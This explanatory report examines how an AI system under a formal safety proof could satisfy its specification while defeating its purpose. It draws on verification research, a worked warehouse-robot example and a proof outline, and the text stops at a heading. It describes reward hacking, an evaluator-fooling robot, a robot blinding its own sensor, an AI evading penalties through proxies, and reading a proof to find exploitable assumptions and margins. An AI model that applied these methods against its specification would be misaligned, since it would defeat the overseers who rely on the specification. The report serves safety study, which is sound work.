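# AI systems that read their own safety proof and exploit gaps between specification and intent

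## What does a safety proof establish, and what does it take for granted?

Formal verification means stating in a mathematical language what a program must do, then proving that the program does it. It is attractive for safety-critical systems and, more recently, for AI because a proof covers every input, not just those somebody tested. A *safety proof* is a machine-checkable argument that every behaviour of a system, under stated assumptions, satisfies a *specification*, which is a property written in a formal language. The *intent* is what the specification's writers wanted it to ensure, whether or not they wrote it down. The *specification gap* is the set of any behaviours that satisfy the specification but go against the intent.

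For most software, the gap between specification and intent is a nuisance that engineers find and patch. The problem is different if the system under proof is a *general reasoner*, meaning an AI system that can plan in many domains and understand documents about itself, including its own specification and proof. Such a system could, in principle, search for the gap. How worrying that is depends first on what the proof covers.

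### A small verified program

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, give a convenient example, a routine that searches a list for a number. They write it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The routine takes a list *a* of length *n* and a number *x*, and returns a position *i*. Its specification consists of three postconditions, conditions that must hold when the routine finishes:

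- 0 ≤ *i* ≤ *n*
- if *i* < *n*, then *a*[*i*] = *x*
- for every *k* with 0 ≤ *k* < *i*, *a*[*k*] ≠ *x*

Positions start at 0, so position *n* is just past the end of the list. Together, the three lines require the answer to be the first position where *x* occurs, or *n* if *x* is not in the list.

The implementation is the code that runs. It starts at *i* = 0, compares *a*[*i*] with *x*, stops if they match, and otherwise adds one to *i* and repeats until the list ends. The *verifier* is the program that checks whether this code meets the specification. It usually needs proof annotations, which here are two loop invariants, facts that hold before and after each iteration. The first is that *i* lies between 0 and *n*, and the second is that *x* does not occur before position *i*.

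The verifier turns all this into a set of logical obligations and sends them to an automatic solver. Before the first pass, *i* is 0 and nothing comes before it, so both invariants hold. If they hold at the start of a pass and *a*[*i*] is not *x*, they still hold after *i* grows by one. If *a*[*i*] is *x*, the routine stops, and the second invariant implies the third postcondition. If the loop ends without finding *x*, *i* equals *n* and the second postcondition requires nothing. The result holds for lists of any length, without the need to test any.

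The three lines don't limit running time, so a version that counted to a trillion before answering would pass. This specification gap is harmless. Specifications also get long for practical programs. Ma and colleagues report a median specification length of 16 lines in a benchmark of textbook algorithms and small libraries, and 117 lines in one that models fixes to widely used Python projects.

### World model, specification, verifier

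Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, carry this scheme over to AI systems that act in the world. The search routine's specification relates an input to an output. Most of what people fear from AI is an outcome, such as an injury, and whether an output leads to an injury depends on facts outside the program. Their scheme therefore joins three components:

- a *world model*, a mathematical description of the environment, from which one can work out what would happen if the system produced a given output
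- a *safety specification*, a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which supplies a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or at least a sound upper bound on the probability that it fails to

In symbols, let *S* be the system, *M* the world model and φ the specification, and write *B*(*S*, *M*) for all the behaviours that *S* can produce in the environment that *M* describes. The theorem is then

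∀ *b* ∈ *B*(*S*, *M*): φ(*b*).

The theorem holds relative to *M* and φ, so people have to judge by other means whether *M* resembles the world and φ resembles what they wanted. In engineering terms, a safety proof provides only verification, not validation. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities from an AI safety conference with more than 100 participants, describes verification as "did I build the system right?" and validation as "did I build the right system?"

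Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a machine that synthesises DNA to order. The specification would require it to refuse sequences that could help to produce pathogens or toxic substances, and the world model would have to relate molecular structure to disease. They list a more limited version, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, among the goals that could be achieved early and easily.

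"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" acknowledges that specifications are harder to write for more open-ended settings. Writing them is routine in automated controller design. It is much harder to specify that a chatbot must never give "harmful" advice, because whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the world and because people disagree about borderline cases of the word. On the paper's scale, hand-written specifications of limited, tractable properties are at level 3. The top level, 7, is a specification that encodes everything humans might want in every context. Nobody has such a specification, and only at that level would there be, by definition, no gap between specification and intent.

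### A proof about the reasoner, or about a checker in front of it

The theorem can be about the reasoner itself, in which case it guarantees that the network's output will have a certain property for any input from a certain set. Or it can be about a separate program that checks the reasoner's outputs before they take effect and lets through only what the specification allows. The second kind of theorem holds whatever the reasoner outputs, so nobody needs to understand the reasoner.

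Proofs about neural networks exist on a small scale. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the obstacles to scaling them up. For networks built from the simplest common unit, the ReLU (which passes positive numbers on and turns negative ones into zero), checking robustness is NP-complete, and a verifier that always reaches a definite answer may need time exponential in the size of the network. Faster methods compute a range that must contain the output, but they are inconclusive when the range is too wide. In practice, graphics processors run out of memory early.

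An annual competition shows how far tools for verifying neural networks have come. The properties it tests are useful, but they are a long way from "never helps anyone build a weapon". The largest network among the scored problems in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) has 138 million parameters. It is an image classifier, and the tools have to determine whether changes to some or all of the pixels can make it mislabel a picture. The benchmark for vision transformers, relatives of the networks behind language models, uses two models of 68,000 to 76,000 parameters with two or three layers each, and tests whether they withstand a change of 1/255 in the value of each pixel.

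Language models pose an additional difficulty because they have so many possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that the models read and write), there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts ten tokens long. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows that a sound verifier that can only query the model needs, in the worst case, a number of queries proportional to the number of inputs. A verifier can avoid this if the inputs are restricted to a set with a compact formal description, which ordinary conversation does not have.

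The nearest thing to a proof about a large model covers one prompt at a time. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) explores the tree of possible responses to a prompt, likeliest branches first, and applies a fixed test to each complete response. If responses with a total probability of 0.90 have passed so far and responses with a total of 0.04 have failed, the probability of a passing response must lie between 0.90 and 0.96, whatever the unexplored branches contain. Wadhwa and colleagues ran this method on open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. The guarantee bounds the probability for a single prompt, and they extend it to collections of prompts only by statistical sampling. It also covers only what the test checks. They point out that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so every evaluation has to use some decidable stand-in.

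*The Singapore Consensus* found in 2025 that the methods then available could not give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave, and the 2026 results do not change that conclusion. When the reasoner is a large model, then, there are no proofs about its general behaviour.

Proofs about a checker do. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built one for AI agents that act by calling tools, for instance to issue a refund or change a booking. They write the policy in Lean, a programming language that doubles as a proof checker. Whenever the agent proposes a call, the checker compares it with the policy, using a snapshot of the company's database and a log of earlier events. It allows the call only if

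- at least one rule permits it,
- every requirement that applies is met,
- no prohibition applies, and
- no piece of evidence is missing or malformed.

The theorem is that any call the checker allows satisfies the policy, under an independent logical definition of what the policy means. It covers every possible call, so it holds however large or capable the model is.

In tests on simulated customer service with five models, agents without the checker executed at least 33 calls that changed something and that the policy forbids. With the checker they executed none, and the checker blocked 1,702 calls. On a second benchmark, attackers tried to hijack the agent with planted instructions. The checker reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the agents had permission only to read records. A broader policy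 would give a better tradeoff between security and task success. The same theorem would hold for it, but security would depend more on how well the policy was written.

The checker evaluates each call separately against the recorded state and does not model what happens afterwards, so it is closer to the search routine than to the full scheme of Dalrymple and colleagues, in which a verifier must approve every output based on its predicted effects. But the arrangement is the same, and it also covers cases where an AI system writes a program together with its proof and a verifier decides whether to accept the pair. So when people speak of a large model reading "its own safety proof", the realistic interpretation today is a proof about the thing that constrains the model, not about the model's own workings.

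### Where a true theorem can fail to protect

Suppose the proof is correct. Harm can still get through in three places, and it helps to keep them apart.

The world model can differ from the world. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for *n* steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, that guarantees only about 37%. A mismatch can also arise in the arithmetic, because many network verifiers model the network using exact real numbers, while the network itself runs on rounded ones. In earlier years the competition's organisers allowed a small tolerance for this. As Ladner and colleagues explain, one tool could then prove a property while another produced a counterexample to it, and both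 could count as correct. The 2026 rules prevent this, though cases very close to the boundary still depend on details of the arithmetic.

A safety proof relies on a *trusted base* that can fail. The base is everything, such as the verifier and the hardware, that must be correct for the proof to mean what it appears to mean but that nobody has proved correct. Verifiers have bugs, like other software. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, and one benchmark hides counterexamples to catch tools that wrongly report a property as proved. The makers of the tool that came second in 2026 say they "vibe-coded" it over two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, so AI systems now write parts of the trusted base. The remedy is to let a large untrusted program find the proof and a tiny trusted one check it. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, the checker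 needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code. The hardware must still be trusted, and they note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the machines they run on.

The specification can also differ from the intent. Even with a perfect world model and flawless hardware, a synthesiser that provably refuses every pathogen on a list will make one that is missing from the list.

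These gaps occurred together in the customer-service experiment. Sankar and colleagues had a language model judge whether agents had broken the companies' original plain-English policies. It flagged 9.7% of episodes without the checker and 6.5% with the checker in place and explaining its refusals. The checker had approved every call in these 88 remaining episodes, and the theorem held in all of them. Some were the judge's own mistakes. Others involved requirements missing from the formal policy, which covers only what a checker of tool calls can enforce. In the rest, a separate model standing in for the confirmation screen wrongly recorded that the customer had agreed, so the checker applied its rules correctly to false evidence. The checker also could not prevent harm in the text of a reply, and attacks of that kind still succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel episodes, down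 from 41.0%.

A capable system might exploit any of these weaknesses. The rest of this report deals mainly with the gap between specification and intent, because better verification doesn't close it. More accurate physics improves the world model, and a smaller proof checker shrinks the trusted base. But the specification gap remains even when every assumption of the proof is true, and a system that exploits it breaks no written rule.

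### Specification gaming, and an early warning

Exploiting such a gap is called *specification gaming*, which means satisfying the literal statement of a goal or rule without achieving what it was meant to achieve. Most of the known cases come from reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, and where the behavior is usually called reward hacking. *The Singapore Consensus* cites a model that found weaknesses in how its programming work was scored, wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning, and produced solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues apply the law to their own proposal. A stand-in for "harm" may track harm well in normal situations but stop tracking it when a system plans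 hard to get around it, so a specification for such a system may have to be very accurate. A specification has one advantage over a reward, in that a system can satisfy it completely, whereas there may always be more reward to collect. But if the system also has a task to pursue, and the intended way of doing it is slow or forbidden, the task again creates pressure to exploit gaps in the specification.

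The worry that this could happen to a formal proof dates back at least to Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), who proposed in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* to train one model to learn from feedback what a user wants, and then to train an agent to satisfy that model. They considered formal verification, which had just reached networks of over a million parameters, as one way to gain trust in the result. The separately trained model could supply the specification, so people would not have to write it by hand, but a correctness proof would then be only as useful as that learned specification was accurate. They also warned that training the agent to be easy to verify, which would simplify the proof, could lead to degenerate solutions that exploit loopholes in the learned specification. They compared this problem to reward hacking and suggested the same remedy, which is to keep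 correcting the specification with user feedback during training.

The passage is short and reports no experiment. In the version it describes, the network doesn't have to read anything. Training pushes it towards whatever passes, so it can settle on a loophole that passes easily without understanding the rule. A general reasoner that can read the specification could find the same loophole by planning, after training has ended, and in a rule that people wrote by hand. The remedy suits that case less well, because once a system is running under a fixed specification and a finished proof, every correction to the specification requires a new proof.

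## How can behaviour satisfy a proven property and still defeat its purpose?

If the theorem is true, the world model is accurate and the trusted base works, then whether a specification gap does harm depends on which of the permitted behaviours the system picks. Let *S* be the set of behaviours that satisfy the specification (*S* no longer stands for the system), and *I* the set that respect the intent. The proof guarantees that the system's behaviour is in *S*. The specification gap is *S* \ *I*, the behaviours in *S* that are not in *I*.

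The system also has a task, and a score *u*(*b*) measures how well each behaviour *b* performs it. If the system picks the highest-scoring member of *S*, it lands outside *I* exactly when

max { *u*(*b*) : *b* ∈ *S* \ *I* } > max { *u*(*b*) : *b* ∈ *S* ∩ *I* }.

In words, the best behaviour in the gap has to score above the best behaviour in both sets. This follows because every member of *S* is either in the gap or in *I*, so the overall winner is the better of the two group winners. (A tie could go either way. The condition assumes that it goes to the intended behaviour.)

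The condition doesn't depend on the size of the gap. Millions of behaviours in the gap do no harm if they all score badly, but a single high-scoring one is enough to cause trouble. The search routine that counts to a trillion before answering is in the gap, but no system scored on speed would choose it.

Engineers already build systems that choose in roughly this way. In *shielding*, a reinforcement learning method, a separate program called the shield stops the learner from taking actions that would violate a formal specification. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) explains that the shield depends on the specification and an approximate model of the environment, not on the learner's inner workings. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) masks unsafe actions at every step of training, and the learner learns to earn reward with the rest. The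 paper counts it as an advantage that the learner can then concentrate on its task, and this does help when *S* and *I* nearly coincide. A learner only approximates the best choice, so it may miss a gap that a perfect maximiser would use.

### The warehouse robot

Imagine a robot that moves parcels in a warehouse where people also work. Its score is the number of parcels it moves in an hour. Its designers have proved that it obeys one rule: whenever the sensor detects a person within 2 metres, the arm moves at no more than 0.25 metres a second. With *d* for "the sensor detects a person within 2 metres" and *v* for the speed of the arm, the rule is

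G(*d* → *v* ≤ 0.25),

where G means "at every moment". G belongs to temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic to sequences of states. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls temporal logic the dominant specification language in the verification of agents built on language models, so the form of the rule is typical, even if the robot is invented.

The robot has four options when people are around. Only the last one fits the intent that nobody gets hurt. The columns on the right show what happens as the designers add the rule and then repair it twice.

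| Behaviour near people | Parcels an hour | No rule | Speed rule | First repair | Second repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the arm fast | 100 | chosen | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Stack pallets so that the sensor sees nobody, then move fast | 95 | allowed | chosen | blocked | blocked |
| Move the arm slowly but let parcels slide fast | 80 | allowed | allowed | chosen | blocked |
| Move slowly | 60 | allowed | allowed | allowed | chosen |

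The speed rule forbids the 100-parcel option, and the proof guarantees that the robot will never take it. The robot instead stacks pallets, blocking the sensor's view, because this lets it move 95 parcels rather than 60. The sensor detects nobody, so *d* is false and the rule allows any speed. The designers' first repair requires the arm to move slowly whenever something obstructs the sensor's view, too. The robot then keeps its arm slow but lets parcels shoot down a ramp past people's legs, which moves 80. The second repair extends the speed limit to everything the robot moves or releases. None of the listed behaviours can now satisfy the rule and still defeat its purpose, so the robot chooses the 60-parcel option.

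The original rule reduced output by only 5 parcels, to 95, whereas working safely would reduce it by 40. Designers who had estimated the output of careful work beforehand could have taken the figure of 95 as a warning. The rule also did very little to protect people. A person behind a stack of pallets is no safer from a fast arm than before, and may be less safe, because now she can't see it coming either.

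A specification can also cause harm by being too strict. Suppose that 0.4 metres a second were a safe speed for the arm, and that a robot working at that speed moved 85 parcels. The rule forbids this, so the behaviour is in *I* but outside *S*. If the rule allowed it, careful work would beat sliding parcels by 85 to 80, and the robot would gain nothing by exploiting the gap, even if nobody had noticed it. Forbidding harmless behaviour lowers the right-hand side of the condition and makes behaviour in the gap relatively more attractive.

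A strict shield can measurably reduce performance. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports experiments with a video game in which two snakes compete for apples. A very strict shield kept the learner away from apples whenever there was a slight risk of a collision, which gave the other snake time to eat its own apples and win.

### Where the rule and the intent come apart

The rule covers a sensor, an arm and a moment in time, while the intent concerns people. There are several kinds of gap between the two, and they overlap, so stacking pallets is an example of two kinds.

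One is *a measured stand-in for the real quantity*. The designers care whether a person is near, and the rule mentions only whether the sensor detects one. Some substitution of this sort is unavoidable. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates a requirement, which is a condition on the world, from a specification, which may mention only what the machine can sense or control. Facts about the environment connect them. If *R* is the requirement, *E* the description of the environment and φ the specification, engineers must show that

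*E*, φ ⊢ *R*,

meaning that *R* follows logically from *E* and φ together. When *E* is false, the software can satisfy its specification perfectly and the result can still be a disaster.

*Software Requirements Specification & Analysis* (Atlee, Berry and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the pattern with Lufthansa flight 2904, which overran a runway in Warsaw in 1993. Reverse thrust was required to be available if and only if the aircraft was moving on the runway. The specification made it available if and only if the system detected pulses from the wheels. This meets the requirement if the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway and the sensor produces pulses exactly when they turn. But on a wet runway, an aircraft can skim along without its wheels turning properly. The software then follows its specification and withholds reverse thrust when the aircraft badly needs it.

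In Warsaw the weather made the assumption false, whereas in the warehouse the robot does so itself. Jackson requires *E* to describe the environment as it will be once the machine is running, and notes that the machine's effects on its surroundings can be very hard to predict. This is demanding for a machine that plans, because "the sensor detects every person within 2 metres" has to remain true under every behaviour in *S*, so *S* must not include any behaviour that would make it false. DeepMind (2020) gives a real case that resembles the pallets. A robot trained on human judgements of whether it had grasped an object learned to fool the evaluator by hovering its hand between the object and the camera. The evaluator's view of the scene stood in for a successful grasp, and the robot could change that view without grasping anything.

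Whether such a failure counts as a specification gap or an error in the world model can depend on how the rule is worded. If the rule had mentioned people, and the world model had assumed that the sensor detects everyone, the behaviour with the pallets would have exploited an error in the world model. Because the rule mentions detection instead, the theorem remains true even in a perfect model of the warehouse, pallets included, so the failure is a specification gap.

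Stacking pallets is also a case of *vacuous satisfaction*, which means meeting a conditional rule because its condition never holds. Logic treats "if *d*, then slow" as true whenever *d* is false. This can be harmless, as when a robot satisfies the rule by working in an empty aisle. It becomes a gap when the rule's condition is false but the situation the designers had in mind is still present.

This problem is familiar from reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of systems that are correct by design. There, the specification usually has the form "assumptions → guarantees": if the environment behaves in certain ways, the system must do its job. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a football coach who promises a win provided that none of his players gets injured. If the match is going badly, he can keep his promise by injuring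 a player. Their formal example is

(GF *r* ∧ G(*r* → X(¬*r* W *g*))) → G(*r* → X *g*),

where *r* is a request, *g* is a grant, F means "at some later moment", X means "at the next moment" and ¬*r* W *g* means that no request comes before a grant. The left side contains the assumptions, which are that requests never stop coming for good and that nobody repeats a request before a grant. The right side guarantees a grant immediately after each request. A system that never grants anything satisfies the whole formula. After the first request, the environment may not make another until a grant arrives, and none ever does, so the requests stop. The assumptions are then false and the system owes nothing.

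Under the standard reading of such a formula, a system fails only when the assumptions hold and the guarantees do not. The other three combinations satisfy the formula equally well, so any further preference, even one for small circuits, can decide between them. Bloem and colleagues describe a system that must serve two kinds of request, on the assumption that the two never arrive at once. If they ever do, the system can ignore every later request and still satisfy the formula. An optimiser looking for the smallest circuit may use that freedom without understanding the formula.

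One widely used variant of synthesis tries to exclude this behaviour by requiring the system to keep its safety guarantees at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. This rules out the system that never grants, because it breaks its guarantee one step after the first request, before the environment has broken any assumption. But if the guarantee changes from "a grant at the next moment" to "a grant at some later moment", the variant no longer rules that system out, because there is never a moment at which the grant is definitely too late. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) proposes admitting only assumptions that the environment can fulfil, so that the system can't trivially make them false. Bloem and colleagues discuss a similar check, that the environment can keep the assumptions whatever the system does, and call it rather strong. The warehouse would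 fail this check because the robot's job is to move large objects, which block sensors.

The sliding parcels cause a harm that nobody named, because the designers pictured an arm hitting someone and wrote a rule about arms. Wi-Fi encryption had a similar gap for years. A device and an access point agree on a key through a handshake, which had been mathematically proved to keep the key secret and confirm both sides' identities. In 2017 researchers showed that an attacker who replays one message of the handshake can make a device install the same key a second time. This resets a counter that should never repeat under one key, which lets the attacker decrypt traffic even though the key stays secret. *Modelling of 802.11 4-Way Handshake Attacks and Analysis of Security Properties* (2020) confirmed that formal models open to the attack violate none of the security properties in the Wi-Fi standard.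 It also proposed another property that those models do violate, and enforcing it stops the attack, so the gap was easy to close once found. *No Attack Required* (2026) found a similar gap in the written rules for today's AI agents, where some rules guard certain named operations but leave open another command that does the same thing.

A rule can also have *a limited time span*. The warehouse rule applies only while someone is near. A robot alone in an aisle could build a tall, unstable stack at full speed and leave, and the stack could fall on a person an hour later without the robot ever violating the rule. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) found a similar gap in "passive safety", an established property which means that a mobile robot never collides with anything while it is moving. They proved it for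 a broad class of controllers and pointed out that it still allows a robot to "go kamikaze and stop in unsafe places", for example right in front of a vehicle that can no longer brake, because the robot is stationary when the collision happens.

They then proved a stronger property, passive friendly safety, under which the robot must also leave moving obstacles enough room to avoid a collision. The proof of passive safety requires knowing only how fast the obstacles can move, but the proof of passive friendly safety also requires a minimum for their braking power and a maximum for their reaction time. Closing the specification gap therefore made the proof depend on more assumptions about the world, any of which could be wrong.

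Many rules also apply only to a particular agent, which leaves room for *an action done through another agent*. The warehouse rule restricts one robot's arm. If that robot can pass its parcels to a second machine that no rule covers, the parcels can travel past people at any speed. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) examines an argument in which a powerful agent gets around restrictions by acting through people or organisations, or by building tools and successors to which the restrictions don't apply. The paper assumes an agent capable of arbitrarily powerful optimisation and takes no position on whether such an agent is realistic. It also lists dismantling the mechanism that enforces the restriction, but that is an attack on the trusted base, whereas an agent that uses proxies can satisfy the restriction while the mechanism keeps running.

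The snake experiments show this gap on a small scale. In one version, the learner got 100 points for winning and 10 for an apple, and the shield blocked moves that risked crashing the learner's own snake. The learners trained with a shield paid little attention to apples and concentrated on cutting off the other snake so that it crashed into them, which became their main way of winning. With the shield on, they won between 906 and 925 of 1,000 games and never lost through a collision. The researchers had set the rewards to encourage this style of play, but the shield would not have helped designers who wanted no crashes at all, because the property covered only collisions for which the learner's own snake was to blame.

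Finally, a system can achieve safety by doing nothing. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *When AI Follows the Rules but Misses the Point*, by the finance professor Wei Jiang, describes an AI system that had to design a railway network with the lowest possible collision risk and halted every train. The anecdote isn't attributed to a named study, but the logic is sound, since almost any rule of the form "never do this" permits complete inactivity.

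Under the selection condition, inactivity becomes a danger when the score leaves out the job, or when the rule is so strict that hardly any useful behaviour remains in *S*. A warehouse robot that stands still moves no parcels, so it scores 0 against 60 for careful work, and a system using that score won't choose to stand still. The railway's only goal was to avoid collisions, so halting the trains was the best possible solution. Mitsch and colleagues guard against over-strict rules by adding what they call liveness proofs, which show that a safe robot can still reach its destination and get through intersections. These proofs establish that there is at least one way to do so, but whether a particular robot takes it depends on how it chooses.

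### The nearest unblocked strategy

Each repair in the warehouse removed the robot's best option, and the next best was nearly as bad. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, argues that this is to be expected. If a system judges *X* best and its programmers add a penalty that covers *X*, its new best option may be the one most similar to *X* that the penalty doesn't cover.

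The article tells a story about an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps with the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, so the programmers penalise that. It turns to cocaine, and when the programmers ban a list of drugs, it starts researching one that isn't on the list. When the penalty covers all psychoactive drugs that the AI administers by force, it plans to build a separate machine to administer them, then to pay humans to do it, then to run advertisements so that people take heroin voluntarily. The programmers penalise each of these plans, and the penalties seem to work until the AI becomes too capable for the programmers to correct and finds a way to alter brains directly. The story shows several of the gaps described above, including the unnamed harm and the use of other agents.

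Let *S*₀ be everything the system can do, *S*₁ what the first rule allows, *S*₂ what remains after one repair, and so on. Each set lies inside the one before, so the best available score can only stay the same or fall. In the warehouse, it falls from 100 to 95, then 80, then 60. Repairs end when nothing left in the gap scores above the best intended behaviour, so a gap whose best behaviour scores 50 parcels would never need one. The number of repairs depends on how many separate ways the system can score more than 60 while endangering people, and nobody has a list of these for a real warehouse.

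The system's next option is likely to be similar to the banned one. Stuart Armstrong argues in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* that the banned behaviour was probably there because it scored high, so similar behaviours probably score high too. He suggests that the system could learn what its patches have in common. The argument is about typical scores and is not a theorem. The harm also carries over only if it has the same cause as the score. Moving parcels fast past people raises the robot's output and endangers the people, so any substitute that preserves the speed preserves the danger. If the robot instead left its motor humming loudly all night, banning that would not reduce the number of parcels it moved, so it would have no reason to look for another way to make noise.

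Arbital lists three conditions under which the problem should recur:

- The system chooses actions by their consequences, or runs some other search in which a block at *X* leads to an *X*′ that meets the same criterion.
- The domain is so rich that nobody can be sure of having described all the relevant neighbours of *X*. In noughts and crosses one can check every square and rule out a near-equivalent of the centre. One can't do that with chemicals that make people feel good.
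- The system has no exact definition of what people value in that domain. Chess is too complicated for anyone to list the good moves, but a chess program has an exact definition of a win and needs no endless patches.

The warehouse robot meets the first condition because it maximises parcels, and the third because its score ignores injuries. The version in the table fails the second because it has only four options, so two repairs are enough, but a real warehouse has more options. The article's evidence is the invented story and the observation that people often respond to a new law by doing something that barely complies with it. The article concedes that people obeying laws are a poor analogy for algorithms.

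In the story, the AI also becomes more capable between patches, which matters for proofs because a system can choose only from behaviours it is able to discover. If *F* is the set of those behaviours, the system chooses the best member of *S* ∩ *F*. A robot that has never worked out how pallets affect its sensor will move slowly and deliver its 60 parcels, and its designers may conclude that the rule works. After an upgrade to its planning software enlarges *F*, the robot moves 95 parcels, even though the rule and its checker are unchanged and the theorem is still true.

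Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments below the article that designs of the form "maximise this, except for these bad solutions" look so hopeless that reasonable people won't build them. He saw the problem as a reason not to give AI systems explicit goals to maximise, and thought a sensible design wouldn't have to solve it. The article's author replied that the two of them might disagree about whether advanced systems will maximise anything over a rich space of options, and expected that such systems would.

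Christiano's optimism is only partly convincing for systems under a safety proof. A shielded learner maximises a reward within a fixed set of permitted actions, which is close to the design he expected people to avoid. So far researchers have mostly used shielded learners in grid worlds and simple games, where they can model the relevant dangers well and the condition about rich domains hardly applies. The design would be much riskier for a general reasoner with access to a whole warehouse or a company's computer systems. His point does hold for a system that doesn't maximise a score. The selection condition doesn't apply to such a system, and it might not exploit a gap in its specification.

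Arbital recommends replacing the list of banned behaviours with a list of approved ones. Sankar and colleagues' tool-call checker already works this way. But approval has to take account of circumstances, because any useful list for a warehouse robot would include stacking pallets, and that isn't always safe.

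## What does a system gain by reading the specification and the proof?

A general reasoner may be able to read a list of approved actions and the proof that something enforces it. Reading them doesn't change *S*, the set of behaviours that satisfy the specification, but it can enlarge *F*, the set of behaviours the system can discover. How much *F* grows depends on which documents the system has and how well it would have done without them.

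The specification alone defines what is allowed. Given the warehouse rule, G(*d* → *v* ≤ 0.25), and a record of the sensor's detections and the arm's speed, anyone can check whether the robot complied. A careful reader will also notice that the rule covers only detections and the arm, and may think of cases it misses, such as those involving pallets and sliding parcels. But only the proof explains why the designers are sure that the robot will obey the rule.

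### A proof outline for the warehouse robot

An arm can't slow down instantly, so the controller has to start braking before anyone is within 2 metres, or the arm would break the rule while it slowed. Suppose the robot's base is parked and the sensor reports the distance *r* to the nearest person it detects, or infinity if it detects nobody. Then *d* means *r* ≤ 2. The controller checks *r* ten times a second. If *r* is at least 3 metres, the arm may move at any speed up to its maximum. Otherwise the controller brakes the arm to 0.25 metres a second or less and keeps it there until *r* is at least 3 metres at a later check.

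The proof makes four assumptions:

- *r* never falls by more than 2 metres a second
- braking takes at least 5 metres a second off the arm's speed every second
- the arm's top speed is 2.25 metres a second
- the controller never misses a check

Its central step is an invariant, a condition that holds at every moment:

*v* ≤ 0.25 or *r* ≥ 2 + 0.4(*v* − 0.25).

In words, either the arm is already slow or the nearest detected person is far enough away for it to brake in time. The factor 0.4 is 2 divided by 5, because the arm takes a fifth of a second to lose 1 metre a second of speed, and a person can come 0.4 metres closer in that time.

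The arm starts at rest, so the invariant holds at the start. Suppose it holds at some check. If *r* is at least 3, the arm is free for a tenth of a second, and *r* can fall by at most 0.2 in that time, to no less than 2.8. At top speed the invariant requires *r* to be at least 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.8, so it still holds. If *r* is below 3 and the arm is fast, braking lowers the required distance by at least 0.4 × 5 = 2 metres a second, and *r* can't fall faster than that. If the arm is already slow, it stays slow. So the invariant always holds, and it implies the rule that whenever *v* is above 0.25, *r* is above 2 and *d* is false.

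A reader of this outline learns several things that are not in the rule. The assumption about *r* is about a sensor reading, and a reading changes gradually only if people come into view gradually. Someone who steps out from behind a stack of pallets 1 metre from the arm makes *r* jump from infinity to 1. The arm may then need half a second to slow down, and it breaks the rule in the meantime. A robot that knew only the rule might stack its pallets beside a busy walkway. If it also knew the proof, it could work out that it stays within the rule only while hidden people stay hidden, and choose a place where nobody is likely to step out. (So the pallets exploit the specification gap alone while people remain behind them, and an error in the world model once somebody appears.)

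The assumptions are sufficient for the rule to hold, but not necessary. For example, someone can run at a stationary arm at 4 metres a second without causing a violation. A system that reads the outline learns where the guarantee ends, which is useful, but the outline does not by itself show how to break the rule.

It also shows what the guarantee doesn't depend on. Neither the rule nor the assumptions cover the speed of a parcel that has left the arm, so the robot can send parcels down a ramp at any speed without weakening any step of the argument, as long as they don't block the sensor. Pallets are riskier because they affect *r*.

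The system can also find safety margins in the proof. The controller's 3-metre threshold consists of the 2 metres in the rule, 0.8 for braking and 0.2 for the wait between checks. If the brakes are twice as strong as the proof assumes, 0.4 metres is enough for braking, and the arm could continue at full speed until someone was 2.6 metres away. A checker that enforces only the 2-metre rule would allow this, but one that enforces the 3-metre threshold would not. Using up the margin would not break the rule, but it would remove protection that the designers may have been counting on, for instance when somebody runs.

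Published proofs about robots contain the same kinds of information. Mitsch and colleagues also proved a property called passive orientation safety, which makes the robot responsible for collisions in front of it and at its sides, but not from behind. A reader therefore learns that the theorem does not rule out collisions from behind. Because each of their proofs covers a class of controllers, engineers can often fit a better sensor without redoing the proof, and a reader can see how much the robot's behaviour can change before the proof stops applying.

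The individual steps of a proof may be of little interest. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes certificates in which an automatic solver justifies its answer with a list of logical clauses, each with the numbers of the earlier clauses that support it. A program can check this list quickly, but reading it teaches little about the software. The theorem's statement, the invariants and the assumptions are more informative. Philipp's project also publishes a "trust manifest" with each program, which lists every unproved assumption, trusted file reader and tool whose output nobody checks. Users need the manifest to decide whether to rely on the program, but an attacker could also use it to choose where to start.

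### Reading compared with trial and error

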